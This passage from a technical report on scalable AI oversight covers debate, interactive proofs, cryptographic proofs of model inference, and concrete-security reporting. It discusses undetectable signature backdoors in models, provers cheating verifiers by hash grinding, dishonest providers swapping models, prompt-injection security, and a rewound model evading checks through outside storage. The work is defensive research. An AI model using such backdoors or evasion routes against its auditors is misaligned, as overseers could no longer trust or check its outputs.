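All these judges were language models, whereas debate is meant to help people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked 507 people in five experiments to choose between a true and a false statement about unfamiliar technologies. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. The share of people who chose correctly rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after they read a debate. Talking to a single model that argued for one side did not help. With roughly a hundred people per experiment, the standard error is about 5 points (own arithmetic), so the improvement is fairly clear but the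 final score is not clearly better than guessing.

Weighted group voting further improved people's accuracy, from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Results for model judges were mixed. After reading debates, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. Larger panels of models did no better. When several copies of the same model discussed a debate, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

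## Interactive proofs with a single untrusted model

In an interactive proof, a verifier checks a claim made by a single untrusted prover, which can be much more powerful, by asking it random questions. If the claim is false, the verifier rejects it with high probability, however the prover answers. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) proposed using such proofs to supervise AI because debate assumes two equally able models, one of which argues for the truth and exposes the other's mistakes.

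For models with tens of billions of parameters, engineers can already prove that a fully specified computation, such as running a given prompt through given weights, was done correctly. No method works in general for computations that depend on human judgement, and researchers have barely tested the methods that work in special cases.

### Checking a sum without adding it up

Many proofs of computation use the sum-check protocol, which lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial over a huge number of points. Suppose a prover claims that g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3y + xy sums to 15 over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. All arithmetic is modulo 101.

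1. The prover adds up over y only and sends the result, 5 + 5x. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 15.
2. The verifier picks a random x, say 7. The prover's line gives 40 there, so the claim is now that g(7, y) adds up to 40 over y = 0 and y = 1.
3. The prover sends g(7, y) = 15 + 10y. The verifier checks that 15 + 25 = 40 and picks a random y, say 20, where the line gives 215, or 13 modulo 101.
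4. The verifier computes g(7, 20) and checks that it is 13.

A prover who claims the sum is 16 has to send a different line in step 1. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so unless the verifier picks that one value out of 101, the prover has to defend another false claim. With v variables, polynomials of degree d in each variable and a field of p numbers, a cheater succeeds with probability at most vd/p. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) formalises the protocol in the proof assistant Isabelle.

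The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, checks a neural network written as layers of additions and multiplications. Each value in a layer is a sum over all pairs of positions in the layer below, where every term is zero except the one for the pair that feeds into that value. One sum-check therefore turns a claim about a layer into a claim about the layer below. The verifier checks the last claim, which is about the prompt and the weights, against a short commitment to the weights that the provider published earlier.

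In a network with 100 layers of 2^24 values each, specifying a value's position in a layer takes 24 bits and specifying a pair of positions takes 48. Each layer therefore needs 48 rounds, and the whole proof needs 4,800. The polynomials have degree 2 and the field has about 2^61 numbers, so a cheater's chance of passing by luck is about 2^-60 in any one round and 2^-48 in the whole proof (own arithmetic, leaving out smaller errors between layers). This is ample for a live exchange, since a cheater making a thousand attempts a second would succeed about once in 9,000 years.

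### Replacing the verifier with a hash

Verifiers usually don't want to stay online to ask 4,800 questions. The Fiat-Shamir transform replaces the verifier's random choices with a hash of the conversation so far, so the prover can produce the whole proof alone and anyone can check it later. But a cheating prover can then vary its message in one round until the hash gives a value that lets a false proof pass, and nobody sees the failed attempts. This takes about 2^60 hashes, which one AI chip would need four days to compute at the gate counts used earlier (own arithmetic).

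Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) give the same reason in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* for why 40 bits of security are enough in a live exchange while hash-based systems aim for 128. A larger field solves the problem. If the field had 2^124 numbers instead of 2^61, the cheater in the example would need 2^123 hashes.

Some problems with the hash remain even with a larger field. Security proofs for the Fiat-Shamir transform treat the hash as a random function, which no real hash is. The blog post *how to prove false statements part 2* (2025) warns that such idealised models can make people confident in schemes that are totally insecure. Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025), in *How to Prove False Statements*, found a failure of this kind in the hash-based version of GKR. All earlier examples involved protocols designed to fail. In the new attack, the cheater chooses the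 circuit and builds the hash function into it, so the circuit can compute the verifier's choice in advance.

In *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, the security writer Bruce Schneier wrote that the situations where the attack applies were still highly contrived, and he did not expect practical attacks to follow. The attack does not carry over directly to a language model, because the model's layers do not compute the verifier's hash function. Still, it gives an auditor good reason to specify the circuit rather than accept one from the provider.

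Another assumption failed late in 2025, when cryptographers disproved the strongest form of a popular conjecture about Reed-Solomon codes. Many proof systems commit to data with these codes, which stretch a list of numbers so that any two different lists end up differing in many places. The verifier samples a few places to check that the prover's list is close to a properly stretched one. If stretching doubles the length, the proven bounds give about half a bit of security per sample, while the conjecture gave a full bit. Reaching 100 bits therefore takes about 200 samples under the proven bounds, instead of 100 (own arithmetic). Designers who had relied on the conjecture had to take more samples or accept a weaker guarantee.

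### What it costs to prove a language model's output

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that proves every token of a reply from a 32-billion-parameter model on a single graphics card. It uses the proven bounds for its Reed-Solomon code and draws the random values for its sum-checks from a field of about 2^124 numbers. The error per round is 2^-103, and 30 of those 103 bits come from a puzzle that the prover must solve for each attempt. A cheater would need about 2^103 hashes, or 250 years of Bitcoin mining (own arithmetic).

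Solberg also reports figures for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an older system, zkLLM. The systems ran on different hardware, so the times in the table are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | Text covered | Proving time | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | one inference | 388 seconds | 183 kB |
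| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 135 MiB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 16,384 tokens | 398 seconds | up to 477 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | 24 windows of 1,024 tokens | about 220 seconds (own arithmetic) | 18.8 MB per request |

FlashProve's model uses only 16 billion of its parameters for each token, and by default each proof checks a single token. Proving time can grow more slowly than model size. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving how a model was trained, a 104-fold increase in parameters raised the proving time for 512 tokens from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds, excluding the commitment to the weights.

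Sable's proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as producing the text and costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens. A provider that proved a random 1 per cent of its answers would therefore raise its computing costs by about half. If it secretly used a cheaper model for one answer in a thousand, a million answers would contain about 1,000 substitutions, and the 1 per cent sample would include about ten of them (own arithmetic). The auditor would have to choose which answers to have proved after receiving them.

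Size caused one problem that is easy to overlook in an asymptotic theorem. Sable checks steps such as rounding by looking up values in a table, and it counts the lookups modulo a prime near 2^31. If a cheater looked up a false value a number of times equal to that prime, the count would be zero. A sequence of 16,384 tokens needs 7 × 10^11 lookups, over 300 times the prime, so Solberg splits them into batches of at most 2^30.

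Sable also has to change the model, because ordinary inference uses floating-point numbers and its results can vary with the hardware and the order of additions. Sable uses an exact integer version instead, which picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions in a standard text. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, is 8.3 per cent higher. On two Qwen3 models, accuracy on tests of knowledge and school mathematics stayed within 1.7 points of the original. The guarantee holds only for the integer version, which is a changed design in the terms of step 7.

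Sable's proofs also reveal a little about the computation, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, which FlashProve hides. Sable is therefore meant for open-weight models and for auditors, who need 19 seconds on one processor core to check a 4,096-token proof.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a lighter protocol. The prover commits to all the model's intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then opens only those along one path through the network. The verifier finishes in 12 milliseconds, but checking one path can miss a change elsewhere in the network.

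Even a perfect proof of inference shows only that certain weights produced a certain output from a certain prompt. The output may still be false or harmful. If the bank with the backdoored loan model demanded a proof with every decision, the dishonest company could supply a valid one each time, because its model did approve the application. The proofs would only prevent the company from swapping the model later.

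### Why human judgement is different

Sum-check requires evaluating the computation at points like x = 7, although the original computation is defined only for inputs of 0 and 1. Human judgement can't be evaluated at such points. A lawyer can judge whether clause 12 of a contract is fair, but no clause corresponds to a random element of a field.

A proof system relativises if it still works when the prover and verifier can both consult an arbitrary oracle. AISI's alignment team thinks an interactive proof must relativise to be relevant to AI safety, because the oracle can represent a person or a database.

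*Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that no efficient proof system does this for every computation. If a computation takes t steps and can query a random oracle, the number of queries the verifier needs must grow at least as fast as t. Neither allowing interaction nor assuming that the cheater has limited computing power removes this limit.

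That theorem is asymptotic, but a simple case gives exact numbers (own derivation). Suppose the output is "yes" only if a million answers are all "yes", and one answer at a random position is actually "no". The cheater claims it is "yes" but is otherwise honest. Until the verifier asks about that position, the exchange looks exactly like an honest proof of a true claim. A verifier who asks q questions finds the lie with probability at most q in a million, so it needs about 667,000 questions to catch the lie two-thirds of the time. In a debate, the opponent would point to the position.

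### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting the computation to be ε-robust, meaning that changing up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers never changes the output. A prover who defends a false output must therefore lie about more than a fraction ε of the answers, and random checks will probably find a lie.

Their simplest protocol uses a hash tree, which commits the prover to a long list and lets it reveal single entries later.

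1. The prover runs the computation and commits to the list of all its questions and answers.
2. It proves, with standard cryptographic tools, that the computation asks these questions and reaches the claimed output if it receives these answers.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε random positions, the prover reveals them, and the verifier puts those questions to the oracle.

Another version needs no cryptography but takes more queries if the computation is adaptive, meaning later questions depend on earlier answers. The prover sends checksums of its answers at every level, and the verifier works from the last level back to the first. This takes on the order of (σ + log d) · d · log d / ε queries, where d is the number of levels and 2^-σ is the acceptable error.

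For example, a computation might use a million human answers, with five levels and a robustness of 1 per cent, meaning that any 10,000 answers could be wrong without affecting the output. Then d/ε is 500. With σ = 40, the soundness factor is about 42 and the logarithm about 2.3, giving roughly 49,000 queries. At 10 seconds each, one person would need 17 working days to answer them, compared with 347 to answer the full million.

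Two later papers reduce the number of queries or remove the interaction. Guan and colleagues let the verifier rewind the prover, which is possible if the prover is a model whose state the verifier can save and restore. The verifier restores the same state before each question, so the prover cannot adapt its answers to earlier questions. *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation* (Goldwasser and Kalai, 2026) constructs proofs that need no interaction and that the prover can update as a conversation goes on. The table compares them at a robustness of 1 per cent. Its figures are this report's own calculations, with hidden constants set to one.

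| Protocol | Rule for the number of queries | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, no cryptography, five levels | (σ + log₂ d) · d · log₂ d / ε, with σ = 40 | 49,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, hash tree | 2/ε per run with error 1/2, 40 runs | 8,000 |
| Goldwasser and Kalai, no interaction | λ/ε, with λ = 128 | 12,800 |
| Guan and colleagues, rewinding | smallest t with (1 − ε)^t at most 2^-41 | 2,828 |

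The communication and the prover's running time are harder to estimate. If each question is 1,000 bits long and the circuit has depth 100, the leading term for communication in the first row is 25 gigabytes, before multiplying by unspecified powers of logarithms. The honest prover's running time is given only as a polynomial, so the bound on it cannot yet be computed, although the bound on human effort can be estimated. Rewinding gives a better bound on the prover's time, which grows only linearly with the size of the computation.

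In Goldwasser and Kalai's proofs, the verifier needs a secret key that hides which of the oracle's answers it will check. They show that short public parameters and a deterministic public check with few queries are not enough to replace the key, even if the computation is just a majority vote. If the oracle signs its answers, anyone can check the proof without querying the oracle, and the computation need not be robust. Signing suits a database, but it would save no time when people are the oracle, because they would have to give and sign all million answers first.

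Chen and colleagues also cover oracles that are low-degree polynomials, for which one query is enough. Any database can be turned into such a polynomial, but the query is at a random point of the field. For a database with a billion entries, answering it requires combining all of them (own arithmetic), which a computer can do in seconds. A person cannot answer such a query at all, so this result does not apply to human judgement.

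### Whether real tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption, because people make mistakes and an output that depends on a single answer is not very meaningful. They suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority. They leave open which realistic tasks satisfy this assumption.

The paper's opening example probably can't tolerate many wrong answers. In it, a model writes a long contract, which is good only if every passage is correct. With 1,000 passages and one answer for each, changing a single answer can flip the result. Majority votes do not help. If 11 people judge each passage, there are 11,000 answers, but a cheater needs to change only six answers about the same passage. The contract then tolerates only five wrong answers, or 0.045 per cent, and the rewinding rule would require about 62,500 checks, more than the number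 of answers (this report's calculation).

Tasks that measure an overall tendency are more robust. If 95 per cent of a million comments are polite, the claim that at least 90 per cent are polite remains true even if almost 5 per cent of the answers change. But then a random sample of comments is enough to check the claim, without a prover. Guan and colleagues acknowledge this of their own experiment, in which a circuit took a majority vote over as many as 2^26 guesses by a small image classifier. The verifier needed only 74 to 80 queries at an error of 2^-40, but they had selected images with clear majorities, and the robustness was about 30 per cent instead of 1 per cent.

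The protocols are useful only between these extremes, for robust computations that process the answers further or use early answers to choose later questions. The verifier also needs a written description of the computation, and none exists for much of what people want from advanced AI.

In this protocol, a dishonest model can win if the computation is more fragile than the verifier thinks. Prover-estimator debate, by contrast, stays sound even when an argument is fragile.

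An honest model can also fail the checks. The theorems assume the prover has the oracle's exact answers, but a model that stands in for a million human judgements has to predict them. If it is right 99.9 per cent of the time, it has only a 6 per cent chance of passing 2,828 checks without a mistake. The published protocols reject after any wrong answer, but the verifier could allow a few, since the output can tolerate some. About 6,000 checks would be enough to tell an error rate of 0.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent, with a 2^-40 probability of getting it wrong (own arithmetic).

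The oracle in these theorems is also a fixed function, so the theorems don't account for noisy human judgement. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) similarly points out that classical proofs assume the verifier carries out every check exactly.

With rewinding, the guarantee also fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier does not rewind, so an agent with access to files or the internet would have to run in a closed environment. Guan and colleagues assume that saving and restoring the prover uses no resources, although each restore of a real model copies its state.

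### Models trained to prove their answers

In the protocols described so far, ordinary software can produce the proof once the model has supplied its answers. In 2024 Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum proposed self-proving models, which learn to give an answer and then prove to a fixed verifier that the answer is correct.

For example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462 can answer 21 and supply the equation 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071. The verifier checks the equation and checks that 21 divides both numbers. The equation implies that any number that divides both also divides 21, so no common divisor can be larger.

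Soundness holds for every input and every prover. It does not depend on how the model was trained, because the verifier is a separate program. Chen and colleagues note that completeness holds only on average over a distribution of inputs. A model that proves 99 per cent of its correct answers on typical questions may fail on all questions of some unusual kind. The user then gets no verified answer, but does not get a false one either. If the model received a million questions a day, 10,000 would need some other check (own arithmetic), and a hostile user could choose questions of the kind it fails on.

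Someone also has to write the verifier. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models rely on hand-crafted verifiers and proof systems, and studies trained verifiers. People can write a verifier by hand for a common divisor or a Lean proof, but nobody has a hand-written one for the fairness of a contract.

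## How to report concrete security in alignment papers

Many of the calculations so far required guessing the constants, query limits and running times that the original papers left out. Whoever wrote a proof can usually find these figures much faster than a reader can. They fit on one page, and a reviewer can ask for them.

### A one-page template

1. Claim: the theorem in one sentence, with every "for all" and "there exists" in its proper order.
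2. Access and budgets: what each party can read, query and change, and its limits on time, memory, queries and sequential steps.
3. Assumption: the hard problem with its parameters, the best known attack, the work that attack needs, and the date when the author last checked.
4. Bound: the advantage as a formula in those budgets, with every constant.
5. Honest costs: what the parties who follow the construction must spend.
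6. Three sizes: the bound and the honest costs for a laboratory toy, a model with about 10 billion parameters and a frontier model.
7. Falsifier: a result that would show the claim to be wrong at one of these sizes.

The order of the quantifiers can decide whether a system counts as secure. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines security for language-model agents that may read text containing an attacker's hidden instructions. Roughly, an agent is secure if it leaks only what a simpler reference agent could also leak. Suppose the reference agent accepts a guess and replies whether it matches a secret, while an attacker can trick the real agent into sending the whole secret. The real agent passes if the guess may depend on the secret, because the reference agent can then reveal a difference between any two secrets. It fails if the attacker's input must be chosen before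 the secret. A summary that left out the order would make the two guarantees look the same.

If a paper doesn't state what access the attacker has, readers may apply a query-only guarantee to a model that anyone can download. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker by flags that record whether the attacker can see the model, tamper with its training data, alter the context it receives, or query it. A paper also needs to state what its computing budgets count. In the time-lock theorem on prompt filters, counting total operations instead of sequential layers changes the running time of a 70-billion-parameter model by a factor of a billion.

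Hardness estimates can change, as those for HAWK did when they fell sharply in July 2026, but an estimate without a date looks permanent. When a bound omits its constants, readers tend to assume they equal one. That assumption was far too optimistic for the algorithm that refuted the exponential time hypothesis.

If a paper leaves out the resources the honest parties need, an attack or a safeguard can look practical when nobody has the resources to run it. An author can also reach any security level by making the construction too large to deploy. When the Ethereum Foundation set security targets for proof systems, it guarded against this by also capping the size of the proofs, because more security typically means larger proofs (Kadianakis 2025, *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2*).

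Reporting results at only one size doesn't show whether a guarantee gets stronger or weaker as models grow. It can also make an experiment appear to support a theorem that guarantees nothing at that size, as with the 28-by-28 images Bogdanov and colleagues used for their colliding inputs.

No finite experiment can contradict a purely asymptotic claim, because the claim may only begin to hold at sizes larger than those tested. The forgery of MQDSS signatures, for instance, refuted only the designers' claim of 128-bit security. An author who states in advance what result would refute a concrete claim tells attackers what to attempt, and cannot later fall back on the asymptotic claim.

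### The template filled in for the signature backdoor

The black-box theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues works with any secure signature scheme, so a concrete claim requires a specific one. The entries below use ML-DSA-44 and the auditor from the earlier calculation. The arithmetic is my own and counts each step of an attack as one operation.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | For every classifier there is a backdoored copy such that every auditor within the budget tells the two apart with advantage at most the bound. |
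| Access and budgets | The auditor can only query, and sees no backdoored inputs. It has 2^80 operations and 2^29 queries, with no limit on memory or sequential steps. The trainer controls the model and may change 19,361 bits of an input. |
| Assumption | Nobody can forge ML-DSA-44 signatures. The best published attack uses lattice reduction with blocks of 423 vectors, or about 2^123 steps at 0.292 bits per vector. Time divided by chance of success is taken to be at least 2^123 for every attack. Checked December 2026. |
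| Bound | (T + q · c) / 2^123, where T is the auditor's time, q its number of queries, and c the operations needed to run the model once and check one signature. |
| Honest costs | One signature check per input, which takes under a millisecond, and a public key of 1,312 bytes. |
| Falsifier | An auditor within the budget who finds an input on which the two models differ, or a forgery that takes far fewer than 2^123 steps. |

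Of the three model sizes, the toy is an image classifier and the other two are language models that give yes-or-no verdicts on long documents. Each query to the language models is 20,000 tokens long, with one signature bit per token. Developers seldom publish the size of frontier models, so I assume 2 trillion parameters for the last column, all used for every token.

| | Toy, 1 million parameters | 10 billion parameters | Frontier, 2 trillion parameters |
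|---|---|---|---|
| Input size | 3,072 values | 128,000 tokens | 1 million tokens |
| Share of the input that the trainer changes | does not fit | up to 15% | up to 2% |
| Operations to answer the queries | 2^50 | 2^78 | 2^85 |
| Bound on the auditor's advantage | not applicable | 2^-43 | 2^-38 |
| Verdict | holds only for a changed design | holds for long documents | holds for long documents |

Working out these entries reveals two points that are easy to miss in the theorem. First, Goldwasser and colleagues remark that in practice the inputs must have more bits than the security parameter. For 128-bit security that would be 129 bits, but this construction needs 150 times as many. Second, the bound gets slightly weaker as the model grows, because the reduction has to run the model to answer the auditor's queries. For the frontier model, answering them takes more computation than the auditor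 has.

An Ed25519 signature is much shorter, so it would fit at all three sizes. Until the end of November 2026, an author could have reported 2^126 steps for the best attack on it with little risk of dispute. Then the US National Security Agency (NSA) called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography and listed the algorithms that operators should look for in their systems. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concluded from the list that 256-bit elliptic curves, including the one Ed25519 uses, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that ML-DSA is fine. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, was less sure, because the agency's earlier guidance had already specified a larger curve and long RSA keys.

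Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that on 6 December the Foundation said a cryptographic system used by privacy apps such as Tornado Cash was vulnerable to today's computers, though ordinary wallets were safe. An honest entry for Ed25519 would now list the best published attack as 2^126, note that a better one may exist, and be dated 6 December.

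If Ed25519 turns out to be broken, the theorem will give no bound for a backdoor built on it. An auditor with only query access would still gain little without the public key. The trainer would lose more, because anyone with the weights could then use the backdoor.

### An entry with an unknown constant

The time-lock theorem's limit for prompt filters is about t^ε steps, where t is the model's running time and ε is an undetermined number between 0 and 1. An accurate entry for this bound would list ε as unknown and the bound as "cannot yet be computed". The entry can still be informative if it includes how large ε would have to be for the theorem to matter. The table gives this value for a filter that uses 1 per cent of the model's computation, with t counted in operations per token (own arithmetic, hidden constants set to one).

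| | 1 million parameters | 10 billion parameters | 2 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's operations per token, t | 2 × 10^6 | 2 × 10^10 | 4 × 10^12 |
| The theorem covers the filter only if ε is above | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.84 |

The threshold keeps rising towards 1 as models grow, so whatever the value of ε, the theorem stops covering a filter that always gets 1 per cent of the model's computation once the model is large enough. A reader would not learn this from the phrase "filters much cheaper than the model". The entry should also describe what would settle the matter, in this case calculating ε from the assumed hardness of repeated squaring and the losses in the proof.

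### What cryptographers already do

NIST avoids some arguments about exact numbers by defining security relative to known problems. A scheme belongs to security category 1 if breaking it takes at least as much work as finding a 128-bit AES key. Categories 3 and 5 use 192-bit and 256-bit keys, while categories 2 and 4 use the work of finding two inputs with the same hash. Changing how logic gates are counted shifts both sides of the comparison in the same direction. Alignment authors could choose their own references, such as the computation used to train the model. Kaneko's lemma on poisoning already compares the number of examples a defender needs with the number the attacker used.

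The lattice estimator changes whenever its maintainers add an attack or revise a cost model, so careful authors record the version and date with each estimate. They also name the mode, because the choice of mode changed the estimate for ML-KEM-512 by 25 bits.

Publishing challenge instances lets other people test a security estimate directly. In 1991 RSA Laboratories published a list of numbers to factor and offered cash prizes. Teams factored a 330-bit number that year, a 768-bit number in 2009 and an 829-bit number in 2020, so users of 2,048-bit keys can extrapolate from that record. Researchers who prove white-box backdoor theorems could publish networks of several sizes, half of them backdoored, and pay the first person to identify the backdoored ones.

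The closest precedent for alignment is probably the Ethereum Foundation's programme for zkEVMs, which prove that a computer processed a block of Ethereum transactions correctly. Many zkEVMs relied on conjectures that mathematicians had begun to disprove. Kadianakis warned that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80, and set three targets.

| Original deadline | Provable security | Largest proof | Other requirements |
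|---|---|---|---|
| End of February 2026 | no minimum | no limit | Enter the system's parameters in a shared calculator |
| End of May 2026 | 100 bits | 600 KiB | Describe how the parts fit together and sketch why the whole is sound |
| End of 2026 | 128 bits | 300 KiB | Give a formal security argument for the way proofs are combined |

The calculator, Ethereum's *soundcalc*, computes each system's proven security under two methods of analysis and lists the results beside a figure based on the best known attack. The same system therefore has several security levels, depending on the analysis, and readers can see how much of the advertised level depends on conjecture. Alignment research has no equivalent yet, but a calculator for backdoor theorems could take a model's size, an auditor's budget and a signature scheme as inputs, and recompute every published bound when an attack improves.

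In February, *zkEVM Security Sprint* (Khovratovich, Zapico and Kadianakis, 2026) moved the last deadline to early December and asked for architecture papers in three stages. It explained that each component may be sound on its own, but the security of the whole depends on how they fit together. The 128-bit target proved hard to reach. In August the Foundation wrote that deployed systems aim for 128 bits, but that the full guarantee holds only if the conjectures are true.

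### What machine-checked proofs can add

A proof checker such as Lean helps with concrete security when the author writes numbers into the theorem statement, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues did for noisy judgement. No step of the proof can then rely on an unspecified "sufficiently large" value. If the author states only that some constant exists, Lean verifies that it exists but does not supply its value.

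The Ethereum Foundation's *Raising machine-checked security benchmarks to advance hash-based SNARKs through agentic collaboration* (2026) announced an open contest that works this way. The organisers fixed a theorem about Reed-Solomon codes and all its parameters. Contestants, who may use their own AI agents, are scored by how many bits of security they can prove. A program checks that the submitted theorem matches the fixed statement, and Lean checks the proof. The organisers also publish impossibility results so that others can avoid dead ends.

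The same format would suit prover-estimator debate. The organisers could fix an argument of a million steps and a target error, then rank entries by the size of estimator they prove is sufficient. AI systems already prove hard theorems in Lean, so the difficulty of tracing constants through a long proof is a much weaker excuse for omitting them than it was a few years ago.

Formalisation in Lean can check a reduction, but it cannot show that the underlying problem is hard. If the formal statement bounds only a probability, it also gives ε without the running time t.

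### Objections

A figure such as 2^-43 looks more exact than it is, because it depends on a simple count of sieve steps and on the assumption that no attack takes less computation. It also doesn't account for software bugs. Chaliasos and Pham (2026) report in *AI meets Cryptography 2* that their AI auditor found a critical flaw in a library for OpenVM, a system for proving that programs ran correctly. A dishonest prover could use the flaw to make certain false equations pass. The proof system itself was sound, so its security level in bits did not reflect the flaw.

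These are good reasons to give a range, print proven and conjectured figures side by side, and list what the numbers exclude. They give less support for omitting numbers altogether, because a wrong figure is easier to correct than an unspecified polynomial, and if a paper gives no figure, someone else will have to choose one, as Wang and colleagues did for Christ and Gunn's watermark.

Researchers can fill in the template without improving a bound, because it covers only the constants that the proof already contains, and they can enter "unknown". This answers the objection some theorists will raise, that early work should not have to meet engineering standards. The 2022 backdoor paper changed how people think about testing models, and delaying it by a year to work on constants would have been a loss.

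The standard can also rise with the stakes. In a guide, the Ethereum developer group eth-act expects 128 bits of security before proofs become mandatory but accepts about 100 during trials, when little money is at risk. Similarly, a paper that only settles a theoretical question could stop after the fourth item, while one whose abstract gives advice about deployed models should fill in the whole page.

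Human judgement is the hardest case because it has no security parameter. A cipher's designer can lengthen the key, but no similar adjustment can make a human judge 2^40 times more reliable. Villa and colleagues accept that no algorithm can define whether an answer is correct or useful. They assume a rule that labels each answer acceptable or not, and measure how much an attacker raises the system's ordinary failure rate. If a model gives unacceptable answers 3 per cent of the time without an attacker and 10 per cent with one, the advantage is 7 percentage points. This measure needs no security parameter, and people can do the labelling.

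Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, measure advantage in a similar way for agents that read untrusted documents. They subtract the rate of violations on harmless documents from the rate on malicious ones. They also bound the risk that an agent carries out a forbidden action by

r · (q + (1 − q) · δ)

where q is the chance that a defence leaves the forbidden command visible to the model, δ the chance that the model invents the command when it cannot see it, and r the chance that a final check misses the action. With q = 5 per cent, δ = 0.1 per cent and r = 1 per cent, the risk is at most about 1 in 2,000 (own arithmetic, illustrative values). All three can be estimated from tests, but an attacker who adapts to the defence may do better than the tests suggest.

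Both definitions still cover every efficient or polynomial-time attacker, a restriction that rules out no attacker when applied to a single trained model. They specify ε but not t, so an author who uses them should also state the attackers' budget, for example 200 hours of work by ten people with 100,000 queries.

Papers should also report measured figures separately from proven ones. Alpay and Alpay point out that a violation proves a system insecure, while the absence of violations certifies nothing beyond the test. Even against a fixed attack, 1,000 trials without a failure show with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. Showing that it is below 2^-40 with the same confidence would take over 3 trillion trials without a failure (own arithmetic). For a debate protocol, an author can report the protocol's error as proven and the judges' error as measured,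 then add the two. The sum holds only for attackers like those tested.
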